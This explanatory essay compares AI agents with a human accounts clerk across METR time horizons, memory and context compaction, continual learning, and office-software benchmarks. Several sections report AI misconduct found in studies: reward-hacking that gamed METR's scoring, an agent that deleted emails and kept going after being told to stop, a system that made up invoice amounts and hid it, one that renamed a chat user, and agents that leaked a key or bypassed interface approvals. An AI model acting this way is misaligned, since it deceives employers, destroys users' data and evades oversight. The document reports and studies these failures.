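In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that METR's early results roughly followed the formula for compounding errors. Each model seemed to have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, so its success rate halved each time the task length increased by a fixed amount. The human testers' success rate seemed to fall more slowly, and Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures.

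On this account, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, because 2^(−0.32) is roughly 0.8. For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times what METR found. Another METR finding helps explain the gap. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failure rate were constant, tasks of similar length would have similar odds of success. Some of these tasks evidently contained something that GPT-5 couldn't do at all.

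### From four minutes to days

METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in the curve-fitting, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Figures from before and after that date are therefore not directly comparable. In the table, the January values come from METR (2026). The corrected values come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Lee (2026), and from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

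| Estimate | Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, before the correction | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| After the correction | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| | o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
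| | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

GPT-5 had an even lower reading, 2 hours 17 minutes, on METR's original set of tasks. Since estimates for the same model vary this much, an hour's difference between two models with different kinds of estimate may not reflect a difference in ability. Such revisions are far too small to explain the growth from minutes to many hours. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, mainly because models had become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools.

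METR's longest time estimates are the least certain. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including plenty that the model fails. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.5 to 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. In January, METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated.

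Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret. A model sometimes gets a passing score by exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the work, so METR's staff check suspicious runs by hand. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended so much on how these runs were counted that METR regarded no figure as robust. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the horizon as about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. An employer would choose the lowest figure, since the work wasn't done. That figure may understate the model's ability, because it might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving the runs out would overstate ability if models cheat most on the tasks they would otherwise fail.

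In November 2026, METR published longer tasks and new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are a third-hand account of measurements on a changed set of tasks, so they can't simply be added to the end of the table.

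### A contractor's two hours

Critics have questioned both the people METR timed and the way it used their times. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the sample was very small and biased towards the researchers' own peers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than other professionals by as much as individuals usually differ. METR also averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up. Taking failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate.

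The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, found that human time predicts difficulty well overall, but that tasks became hardly any harder for models as human time rose from two minutes to thirty. Within that range, a small improvement in a model can lengthen its time horizon a great deal.

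METR's human testers had roughly the same instructions as the model, and none of the earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with the files that an employee has. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. A contractor might need a morning to work out why one customer has three account numbers, while a clerk who was there when it happened already knows. A system with a four-hour horizon may therefore replace much less than four hours of the clerk's time.

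Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as operating a computer and driving a car. METR found that horizons in these areas grew similarly but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that the horizon is much shorter in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates from companies' own data that systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He gives four hours as the equivalent figure for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Naam estimates that an expert's familiarity with the work could account for up to a tenfold difference, which leaves some of the gap unexplained.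 The comparison is rough because he adjusted OpenAI's number to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and the companies didn't use METR's tasks.

The same data show rapid improvement. An iXBT report in Russian, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives OpenAI's success rates on research tasks, grouped by how long they would take a person. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Systems succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training but only 25% at writing code for running models. Task length alone is a poor guide to what a system can finish, and on freelance projects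 it doesn't predict failure at all.

### When the plan goes wrong

People don't plan their work especially well either. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students in 1994 when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took just over 55. People manage partly because they keep changing the plan. In *A Cognitive Model of Planning* (1979), Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth had people think aloud while they planned a day with more errands than they had time for. They jumped between the outline and the details rather than working steadily from one to the other, and dropped or reordered errands when they noticed, for instance, that one shop was close to another. This is consistent with Bratman's point that plans start out sketchy.

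METR's longer tasks call for some replanning. Its typical example is debugging a complicated program, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only given the previous attempts. A system that does this for hours is doing more than following a list. But the goal stays the same, and a program can check whether the system has reached it. Lee points out that in ordinary workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, the aim may change, and people may disagree about whether the result was good. A system that revises its own steps for days must also keep to what its employer asked for.

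The November report included some tasks that required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can't check the answers to either task. Bookkeeping is different work, but the clerk faces a similar decision in the second week of her audit. She has to judge whether to correct a few misplaced payments along the way or stop chasing debts until she has gone through two years of bank statements.

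## What do they remember and learn from the work they do?

In the clerk's first week, her manager tells her never to email one customer, a restaurant owner, on a Friday, because the owner is too busy to read it and resents the interruption. The clerk will probably remember this for as long as she has the job. After some months she will also know things that nobody told her, such as which excuses mean that a customer has run out of money. Whether a language-model system can match her depends on where it stores what it comes across and whether it gets better at the work by doing it.

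### Where a fact can be stored

A network's parameters, which developers call its weights, hold what it learned in training and are the closest thing it has to skill gained by practice. A model can write a courteous reminder without looking anything up, much as the clerk types without thinking about the keys. But unlike her skill, which grows with use, the weights stay the same, so the model can't store the Friday rule in them.

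The context window serves as a model's working memory. It holds text word for word, and the network can use any of it without a separate search. A person can keep only a handful of unrelated items in mind at once, whereas some recent models take up to a million tokens. This precision takes a lot of computer memory. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, writes that Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes of working data for every token in the window, about 35 million times as much as its weights hold per token of training text. When the run ends, the window's contents are lost unless the scaffold has saved them elsewhere.

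If the context window fills up during a run, many scaffolds have a model summarize the earlier text, then replace that text with the summary. Engineers call this compaction. The summary usually keeps the goal, the progress so far and the next steps, but it loses the exact wording and many details. The system can't recover these unless the scaffold kept the full transcript.

Old transcripts, emails and contracts can be stored in a searchable archive. Retrieval software finds the passages that best match a query, by their words or their meaning, and copies them into the model's context window. The archive keeps everything put into it, so it is a better record of past events than the clerk's memory, but the model can use an archived passage only if a query retrieves it. The clerk, by contrast, remembers the Friday rule when she sees the restaurant's name, without having to search for it.

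Finally, the model or the scaffold can write notes for later runs, such as notes on customers' preferences or the steps of a procedure. The scaffold loads the notes at the start of a run, or the model looks them up. The notes can include some of the firm's unwritten knowledge, but only once someone has put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out that people know more than they can tell. For example, a clerk may be able to hear that a customer is in trouble but be unable to explain how she can tell.

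### No email on Fridays

Suppose the manager types the Friday rule into the chat on the first Monday of the month, while the invoice system is working through 200 accounts. By the afternoon the context window is nearly full. A summary made to free up space might include only that 140 accounts are done and that the rest begin at M. The system could then continue smoothly without the rule.

OpenClaw, a personal assistant program, lost an instruction this way in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had asked it to suggest emails to delete but to do nothing until she told it to. In a post that Willison quotes, she explained that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. The program began deleting emails and kept going when she told it to stop. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw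 memory masterclass* points out that she had given the instruction only in the chat and never saved it to a file.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights. The model deleted nothing before compaction. When told to continue after compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction still left 13 sessions with unapproved deletions, so a system may break a rule even when the rule is in its context window.

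They then placed fifteen instructions of this kind in long records of chats, tool use and research. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. The models that wrote the summaries were small by current standards, so the best products may keep more. As a simple fix, a separate small model read only the user's messages and kept a list of standing instructions, which the scaffold attached to the summary. This preserved over 90% of the instructions. On questions with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54%, close to guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

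Even if the system keeps the Friday rule after Monday, it has to record the rule correctly. The note "Restaurants: avoid Fridays" would stop it from writing to a dozen other customers on Fridays. To test how much such errors matter, Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, scripted the lives of six fictional users, had a language model write their chats and emails from the script, and asked systems questions whose answers followed from the script. The systems got 24% of the questions wrong when they had stored the relevant facts badly, and 2% when they had stored them well.

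By the third week, the rule may be in the notes but never get loaded into the model's context window. In a run that starts from invoice 1052, the model might search for the invoice number and miss the note because it is filed under the owner's name. In the fourth week, the notes may reach their size limit, and the software will delete some to make room. One of Spencer's systems, which kept notes of limited size, correctly answered 96% of questions about the earliest facts after three weeks of history, but only 72% after nine weeks, because it had deleted old entries.

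The rule may also change. If the owner hires a bookkeeper who doesn't want to be contacted on Mondays, the system has to learn the new rule and stop applying the old one. It should also record who said what. A customer may write that the manager has agreed to wait until June, and if the system notes only "payment due in June", it has recorded his claim as a fact. Spencer planted false claims of this sort. The system never repeated one as true when its memory store recorded each claim with its source, but it did with some stores that held only plain statements.

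The wholesaler can enforce a rule this simple without relying on memory, by having a programmer set the email tool to block messages to that address on Fridays. But the programmer can't do this for every preference of every customer, and someone first has to notice that the rule matters.

### Testing memory

Early tests of memory asked questions about long conversations. LoCoMo, from 2024, used invented dialogues between two people. LongMemEval followed with 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. The questions covered facts that had changed, the order of events and points scattered over several conversations, and some had no answer in the record. BEAM used conversations of up to ten million tokens. Spencer cites an audit of LoCoMo that found errors in 6.4% of the answer key and found that a grading model accepted 63% of deliberately wrong answers.

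A system can also answer a question about the Friday rule correctly and still send the email. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) therefore scores what a system does in a simulated world, including whether it acts on the latest version of a fact. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests whether systems can combine facts from many conversations without using outdated ones.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) moved from testing memory of conversations to testing memory of work. Its 451 questions cover what an experienced colleague knows about the software she uses every day: where things are, what happens when she changes something, how to do common jobs and which problems keep coming back. The questions are based on records of language-model systems working on websites such as an online shop and ServiceNow, a program for handling office requests. In the questions about recurring problems,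 an inexperienced worker sends a screenshot and asks for help. In the larger version of the test, each question comes with about 500 records totalling about 115 million tokens, far more than fits in a context window.

Without the records, the best model answered only 14% of the questions correctly, so general knowledge was little help. The best ordinary retrieval system reached 48.5%, and a system that could search the records as files, using prepared guides and small programs, reached 72.5%. OpenAI's coding system Codex reached 69.3% without those aids but took about three minutes per question, while the clerk would usually answer a colleague at once.

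Recognising a recurring problem from earlier cases was the hardest part, and it seems to take more than finding the right records. When Codex, running on GPT-5.4-mini, received only the records that contained the answers, it got 99% of the questions about fixed features right, but only 52% of those about recurring problems.

### Getting better with practice

The clerk's tenth reminder takes her less time than her first. To test whether a system also improves with practice, a researcher must compare it with an identical system that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones. Otherwise, a good score may only mean that the model was already good at the task.

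Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, ran this comparison on puzzles with coloured grids. The solver has to work out a hidden rule and apply it to a new grid. It can ask for up to eight worked examples, and each example or wrong answer costs one point. An unsolved puzzle costs 16. There were 25 rules, and each came up eight times, with breaks in between and a different grid every time, so the system could reuse what it had learned but not an old answer. Afterwards the researchers froze the system and tested it on the same rules and on 100 new ones. They calculated the share of points that its experience had saved:

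S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

U is the number of points the experienced system used, and U₀ is the number the same system used when the researchers wiped its memory before every puzzle. If U₀ is ten and U is eight, S is 20%.

| Model | What it kept | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Notes of its own choosing | 12% | 0% |
| | Worked examples, replayed automatically | 44% | −2% |
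| | Notes, with expert advice on what to keep | 74% | 7% |
| | A program for each rule | 81% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | A program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| | Changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

When GLM chose its own notes, it saved less than a simple store of past examples did, and its 12% saving was not statistically distinguishable from zero. With expert advice, its notes were very useful for familiar rules. On new rules, only changing the weights produced a clear saving. But Qwen achieved this by learning to imitate GLM, a stronger model that could read the expert advice, as a trainee might copy a senior colleague, rather than by trial and error. Qwen is also a very small model, and grid puzzles are very different from debt collection.

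*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests systems on work closer to what an office does. More than fifty professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments each, with later assignments building on earlier ones. In one series, an engineer works out which bug fixes a chip needs, adapts and tests them, and eventually writes a notice for customers. A system has to meet every requirement of an assignment before it can start the next. The best of 17 combinations of model and scaffold, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42% of the assignments. When it could revise a failed submission after a hint about the kind of requirement it had missed, it passed 48% and completed 28 of the 120 series.

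These scores measure how well a system handles connected work. The team did not run the same systems with their memory wiped, so the scores can't be used to tell how much a system learned from earlier series. The scaffold made a large difference. Each of six models did better in the Hermes-Agent scaffold than in OpenClaw, by an average of eleven percentage points when they could revise their work. Better memory may be part of the reason, but the two scaffolds also differ in other ways.

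*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compared tasks done separately with tasks done in sequence. GPT-4o's average score on office tasks rose from 0.23 to 0.31 when it could build on earlier ones, while its score on legal tasks hardly changed. GPT-4o is now an old model, and even with the improvement it left most of the office work undone. Learning from one task can also make a system worse at others. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) points out that a system that uses one scaffold for many kinds of work carries every change it makes for one task into all later tasks.

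### One note, every office

A system with a complete archive can quote a sentence from an email it handled in March, which the clerk usually can't do. It can also share what it has stored with no extra work. If the wholesaler has ten offices, the systems in all ten can read about the Friday rule within seconds of its being added to a common file, though a mistaken note would spread just as fast. The clerk would have to tell nine colleagues about the rule, and some of them would forget. When she leaves, the office loses much of what she knows, but it still has the file.

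Unlike a clerk, a language model can work in several places at the same time, and its weights can also combine the experience. Lenton and colleagues had one system serve two or four users at once, each with different puzzles. When it served more users, training on all their puzzles made it better at rules it had never seen.

### Can notes replace learning on the job?

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes the lack of continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience, as a huge bottleneck and his main reason for doubting that AI will soon match people in general. He objects that notes don't pass on a skill, and compares them to teaching the saxophone by having one student try it, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to another student who has never played. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, took a similar view on the Dwarkesh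 Podcast in October 2025, where he listed the lack of continual learning as one of several reasons AI systems could not yet work like an employee or an intern.

The opposing view is that a long enough context window would be enough. Many employees take six months to become useful, so the scaffold could put six months of work into the window. If a clerk's day produces 30,000 tokens of text, six months comes to nearly four million, about four times what the million-token models can take. That gap is small compared with the growth in context lengths, which Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* puts at thirtyfold a year, though it warns that very long contexts may be slow and expensive to use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds that notes and long windows might work even if people learn differently, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.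 According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also been more optimistic than Patel.

Patel replies that models do worse on contexts longer than those they trained on, and that people learn by compressing experience into intuitions rather than by remembering all of it. He wants what a model learns in a session to go back into its weights. Current methods need too much data to do this for a single firm. The coding company Cursor keeps training one of its models on how people use it, but it pools more than 400 million requests a day into that one model. Patel would prefer to train the original model to make the same predictions without the session in its context window as it would with the whole session there. Lenton and colleagues tried versions of this technique, called self-distillation, on Qwen without success. Patel thinks something of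 the kind could be working by the end of 2027, although in an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast essay he estimated that human-level continual learning would take another five to ten years.

The optimists have some evidence that notes are enough for facts. In Spencer's test, reading all nine weeks of a user's messages worked about as well as the best memory system, though it meant processing roughly twice as much text. The Friday rule fits in one sentence, and a system given that sentence doesn't need to learn the rule as the clerk did. Patel's case is stronger for skills, since notes barely helped with new rules in the grid puzzles. How far notes could replace the clerk's experience therefore depends on how much of it she could write down, which she may not know.

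## How do they use office software, compared with people?

When the accounts clerk needs to mark the overdue invoices in a spreadsheet, she opens it in Excel, reads the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard. A language-model system can work the same way, but it can also change the file without opening Excel. The choice affects how fast the system works, how much the work costs and what goes wrong.

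### By code and by mouse

A structured call is an ordinary tool call, like the invoice system's ledger search. If one of the tools is a command line, the model can also write and run a short program, so it isn't limited to actions that somebody prepared.

With computer use, the scaffold sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as a click at a certain point or some text to type. The scaffold performs the action and sends the model a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. In principle this works with any program that a person can operate, including an old accounting package that doesn't accept structured calls.

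If a spreadsheet lists 10,000 invoices, a program of a few lines can compare every due date with today's and write "overdue" where it applies. The program is no harder to write for 10,000 rows than for ten. A system that uses the mouse, on a screen showing forty rows at a time, needs 250 screenshots just to see all the rows, and any click may land on the wrong cell. An experienced clerk would type a formula once and drag it down the column. The system can do that too, but it has to find the right cell and the small handle at its corner in a screenshot. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) notes that processing 10,000 entries with a program is typically faster and less error-prone than editing them by hand.

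Code is a worse choice when the software's own rules matter. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long computer tasks from XLANG Lab, includes a task to add approved purchases to a workbook. GPT-5.5 edited the data inside the workbook file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 relied more on the program's visible interface and kept the workbook intact, but it missed a colleague's approval of one purchase.

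When a model works from screenshots, the screen may change while it is deciding what to do. In a travel-booking task, an advertisement kept moving around the page. A person closes such a window without thinking, but although the model could see the close button, the button had moved by the time the scaffold clicked.

### Forty-eight professionals at work

Wang, Shao and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared people and four AI systems on the same 16 tasks. The tasks included matching invoices, checking attendance records, writing a job description and designing a company's web page. The researchers left out work that consists mainly of communicating or making decisions. For each task they hired three freelancers with relevant experience, 48 people in all, who could use any software they liked, including AI tools. The AI systems were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, OpenHands with GPT-4o,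 and OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.

A recording program logged people's clicks and keystrokes and took a screenshot with each action. Merging runs of keystrokes cut the average human record from 5,831 actions to 981. The average system run had about 34, partly because a system can type a whole file in one action. To make the records comparable, the researchers divided them into larger steps. They marked a possible new step wherever the pixels changed a lot between two screenshots. A language model then joined neighbouring stretches that belonged together and described the purpose of each resulting step, such as making a set of slides. Finally, the researchers matched each person's steps with each system's, first with a language model and then by hand.

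By this measure, people and systems shared 83% of their steps and almost always did them in the same order. An appendix gives a lower figure, about 75%, for all pairs of people and systems. The overlap was about 84% between systems that reached the end of the task and people who used no AI.

The systems resembled people much less in how they did each step. They wrote programs in 93.8% of runs, even for slides and graphics, whereas people mostly used visual tools such as Excel and PowerPoint. When the researchers compared the smaller actions within each shared step, the systems matched 34.9% of those by people who also wrote programs, but only 7.1% of those by people who didn't. In one task, ChatGPT Agent tried Figma, a visual design program, but spent many steps working out how to use it and then went back to writing code.

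The table gives average scores, as measured by programs that check for a series of intermediate and final results.

| Type of work | People | Four systems, average | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 82.3% | 52.1% | 71.9% (Manus) |
| Engineering | 91.7% | 25.0% | 41.7% (OpenHands with Claude) |
| Computation and administration | 71.5% | 49.3% | 67.4% (Manus) |
| Writing | 94.4% | 64.6% | 91.7% (OpenHands with Claude) |
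| Design | 91.7% | 60.6% | 65.0% (ChatGPT Agent) |
| All tasks | 84.6% | 47.3% | 53.0% (Manus) |

The clerk's work is most like the administrative tasks, where people did worst and the best system scored almost as well as they did. The gap looks even smaller for writing, but there were only two writing tasks, and both required documents with a standard structure. The scores leave out some things that a client would notice. Two thirds of the people who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, and none of the systems did.

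The systems were much faster and cheaper than people. On tasks that both a person and a system completed successfully, the systems took 88.3% less time, or about seven minutes for an hour of human work. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude. But somebody has to check the result. If that person's time costs $30 an hour, the saving with Claude disappears once checking and correcting its work takes 45 minutes longer than it would for a freelancer's.

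About a quarter of the freelancers' recorded workflows involved AI tools. Compared with freelancers who used no AI, those who used it for particular steps worked 24.3% faster, and those who handed over the whole task worked 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug what it produced. The researchers didn't assign people to these groups, and they suspect that less skilled freelancers were more likely to hand over the whole task.

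A better division of labour may be to give people the steps that systems get stuck on. In one data-analysis task, Manus couldn't navigate the folders to find the files it needed. When a person fetched the files, Manus completed the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

### The bills it couldn't read

In another task, workers had to copy amounts from images of bills into a spreadsheet. People found this trivial. One system couldn't extract the amounts, so it made up plausible ones and put them in an Excel file. It never mentioned that it had made them up, even in its written reasoning.

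Economists call this problem hidden action, and the record of the run did little to help with it. The researchers' software summarized such a step as writing a script to extract data from five receipts, because that was all the model had described, but the script contained five invented entries. To find this out, an employer would have to compare the spreadsheet with the receipts, which is most of the work she wanted to hand over.

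When the researchers gave the system a description of how a person had done the task, it went through the bills one by one and filled in the spreadsheet correctly. So it could read the bills, at least with guidance, and hadn't made up entries simply because it couldn't. Wang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that training may encourage such behavior if it rewards a system for producing a file without checking how it got the contents.

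A related fault is replacing the material the user supplied. One system had to write about a company's annual reports, had trouble extracting figures from the PDF files, and searched for the reports on the web. This may be harmless with public documents, but the wholesaler's accounts are private, so a web search could only find different documents.

More ordinary errors were also common. Systems made wrong calculations in 37.5% of data-analysis cases, often because they assumed something the instructions didn't say, such as that they should group entries by date. All four systems are now old, and newer models read images much better, but they still sometimes hand in work that looks finished but isn't.

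### A software firm with no staff

Fourteen of the sixteen tasks came from *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a simulated firm built to test systems on everyday office work. The firm has internal websites for code, documents, project planning and chat. Language models play the employees, so a system can message the finance director for information. Its 175 tasks cover software development, project management, finance, human resources and administration.

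The best system, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. Its score rose to 39.3% with partial credit, which the researchers calculated for each task as

S = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F

where F is 1 if the system finished the task and 0 if it didn't. Half of the score therefore depends on finishing. The two averages imply that on the tasks it failed, the system earned only about a quarter of the points.

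These figures are out of date, but the failures show why office software was hard for systems. They did badly on the document site, which works like Google Drive or an online version of Microsoft Office. One scaffold gave the model web pages as text instead of pictures, and the model often got stuck on a welcome message because it couldn't click the cross to close it. Systems also did worse at administration and finance than at software engineering. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to training, since public text includes a lot of code and few private company accounts. But in the comparison with professionals, engineering was the systems' worst category. That result comes from four tasks, in which the difficulty was often setting up and running software, so the two studies don't show which kind of work is easier for systems.

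One system couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to question in the chat program, so it renamed another user to the name it was looking for. Xu and colleagues did not have people do the tasks, so nobody knows how many a new employee would complete. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) later used the same simulated firm to test systems with a large set of purpose-built tools, which let the systems make structured calls instead of struggling with web pages.

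### Nearly finished expense claims

OSWorld 2.0 is a harder test of computer use than the original OSWorld. The original tasks took people about two minutes, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on a revised version of that test. The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one of them, the system has to claim travel expenses by following a guide, using an old-fashioned claims website, collecting receipts from emails and checking them against a bank account. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim.

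When XLANG Lab published the test in June 2026, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. The systems usually managed the individual clicks and commands. They failed because they lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived while they worked or guessed when they should have asked the user. They also spent less than 7% of their effort on correcting mistakes. Success rates fell as tasks got longer, from 20–24% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks under 45 minutes to zero for every model shown on tasks over 163 minutes.

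Even among tasks that people could do in under half an hour, 44.4% were hard for the systems and only 11.1% were easy. Computer use is also expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, which would buy 1.6 hours of work from someone paid $45 an hour. OpenHands cost far less, at $2 per task, but its tasks were shorter and mostly involved code.

A higher figure has since appeared. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, which makes it look as if performance more than tripled in a few months. But the two numbers count different things. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and there are two ways of turning them into a result. In the notation of *RSIAgent* (2026), which reports both, sᵢ is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks:

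Partial = (100 / N) Σᵢ sᵢ

Binary = (100 / N) Σᵢ 1{sᵢ = 1}

The term 1{sᵢ = 1} counts a task only if every checkpoint passed. Suppose an expense claim has 27 equally weighted checkpoints, and the finance department sends it back because the system failed one by entering the wrong account code. The claim scores 96% on the partial measure and zero on the binary one.

The 20.6% is a binary score, but according to Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, the 72.6% is a partial score. It also comes from a later release of the test and an offline subset of 82 tasks instead of 108. The closest earlier figure for comparison is Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, though the two aren't directly comparable.

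| System | Binary score | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | All 108 tasks, June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | All 108 tasks, June 2026 |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Reported by its developer, which helped to create the test |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | Reported by OpenAI on the 82 offline tasks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Reported by Anthropic with changes to the tasks and grading |

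The figures for Simular Sai and Claude Fable 5.1 come from Steel.dev. Simular Sai finished only 28% of the tasks, despite a partial score almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's 72.6%, so we can't infer much from Astra's score about how many tasks Astra finished. Scores also depend on the scaffold. The one in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives the model a command line as well as a mouse, which makes some tasks much easier. Systems have very probably improved since June, but we can't tell from these scores by how much.

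XLANG Lab also looked for damage that a score wouldn't reflect. One system uploaded a project to a shared site along with a secret access key that it had left in one of the files. Another found that the computer had 398 megabytes of space left and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, filling the disk. In about a third of 216 runs, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface, for example by pulling hidden data out of a web page. That isn't always harmful, and the clerk might welcome a shortcut. But firms often put warnings and approvals in the interface, and a system that bypasses it may skip them.

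### A hundred errands, three times each

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests structured calls and command-line work, without a mouse or screenshots. The researchers wrote its 100 tasks after sorting more than ten million requests that people had made to AI assistants. The tasks are personal errands, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic, but they involve the kind of mess an office worker would recognize. A typical task comes with 188 files, some out of date and some contradicting each other. In November 2026 the researchers ran 12 models in five scaffolds, with three settings for how much the model reasons and three attempts at each, totaling 53,100 runs.

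GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of its attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%, at about a sixth of Astra's cost. An attempt passed only if it met every requirement, and some requirements were strict. In the restaurant task, the models chose the right place in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152, mostly because they didn't name all the files behind the decision, which the user had asked them to do.

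For an employer, it matters more whether a system succeeds every time. Astra passed all three identical attempts on 48.8% of tasks and at least one on 75.1%. If every attempt had the same independent 62.5% chance of success, those figures would have been about 24% and 95%. So success depended heavily on the task. Astra passed about half the tasks every time, failed about a quarter every time and had mixed results on the rest. METR found a similar pattern with GPT-5 on software tasks. Trying again helps only on the tasks with mixed results, and only if someone can tell which attempt was right.

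The choice of scaffold made little difference on average. The five scaffolds' mean pass rates ranged from 42.9% for Claude Code to 45.2% for OpenClaw. The model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the scaffold for 0.36%. However, the comparison includes some very weak models, which makes the choice of scaffold look unimportant. Among the five best models, the scaffold accounted for 16.5% of the variation. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in Hermes but 53.2% in Claude Code, and Astra cost $0.60 per attempt in one scaffold and $1.94 in another.

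Models did almost equally well in Hermes and OpenClaw on ShellBench, but clearly better in Hermes on the Continual Learning Exam. The results may differ because ShellBench tasks are separate, so a scaffold gains nothing from remembering earlier work. OpenClaw ranked first on ShellBench, but some of the ShellBench researchers also work on OpenClaw. When they removed the requirements about naming sources and using current information, OpenClaw fell to fourth and Codex ranked first, so the ranking of scaffolds isn't very reliable.

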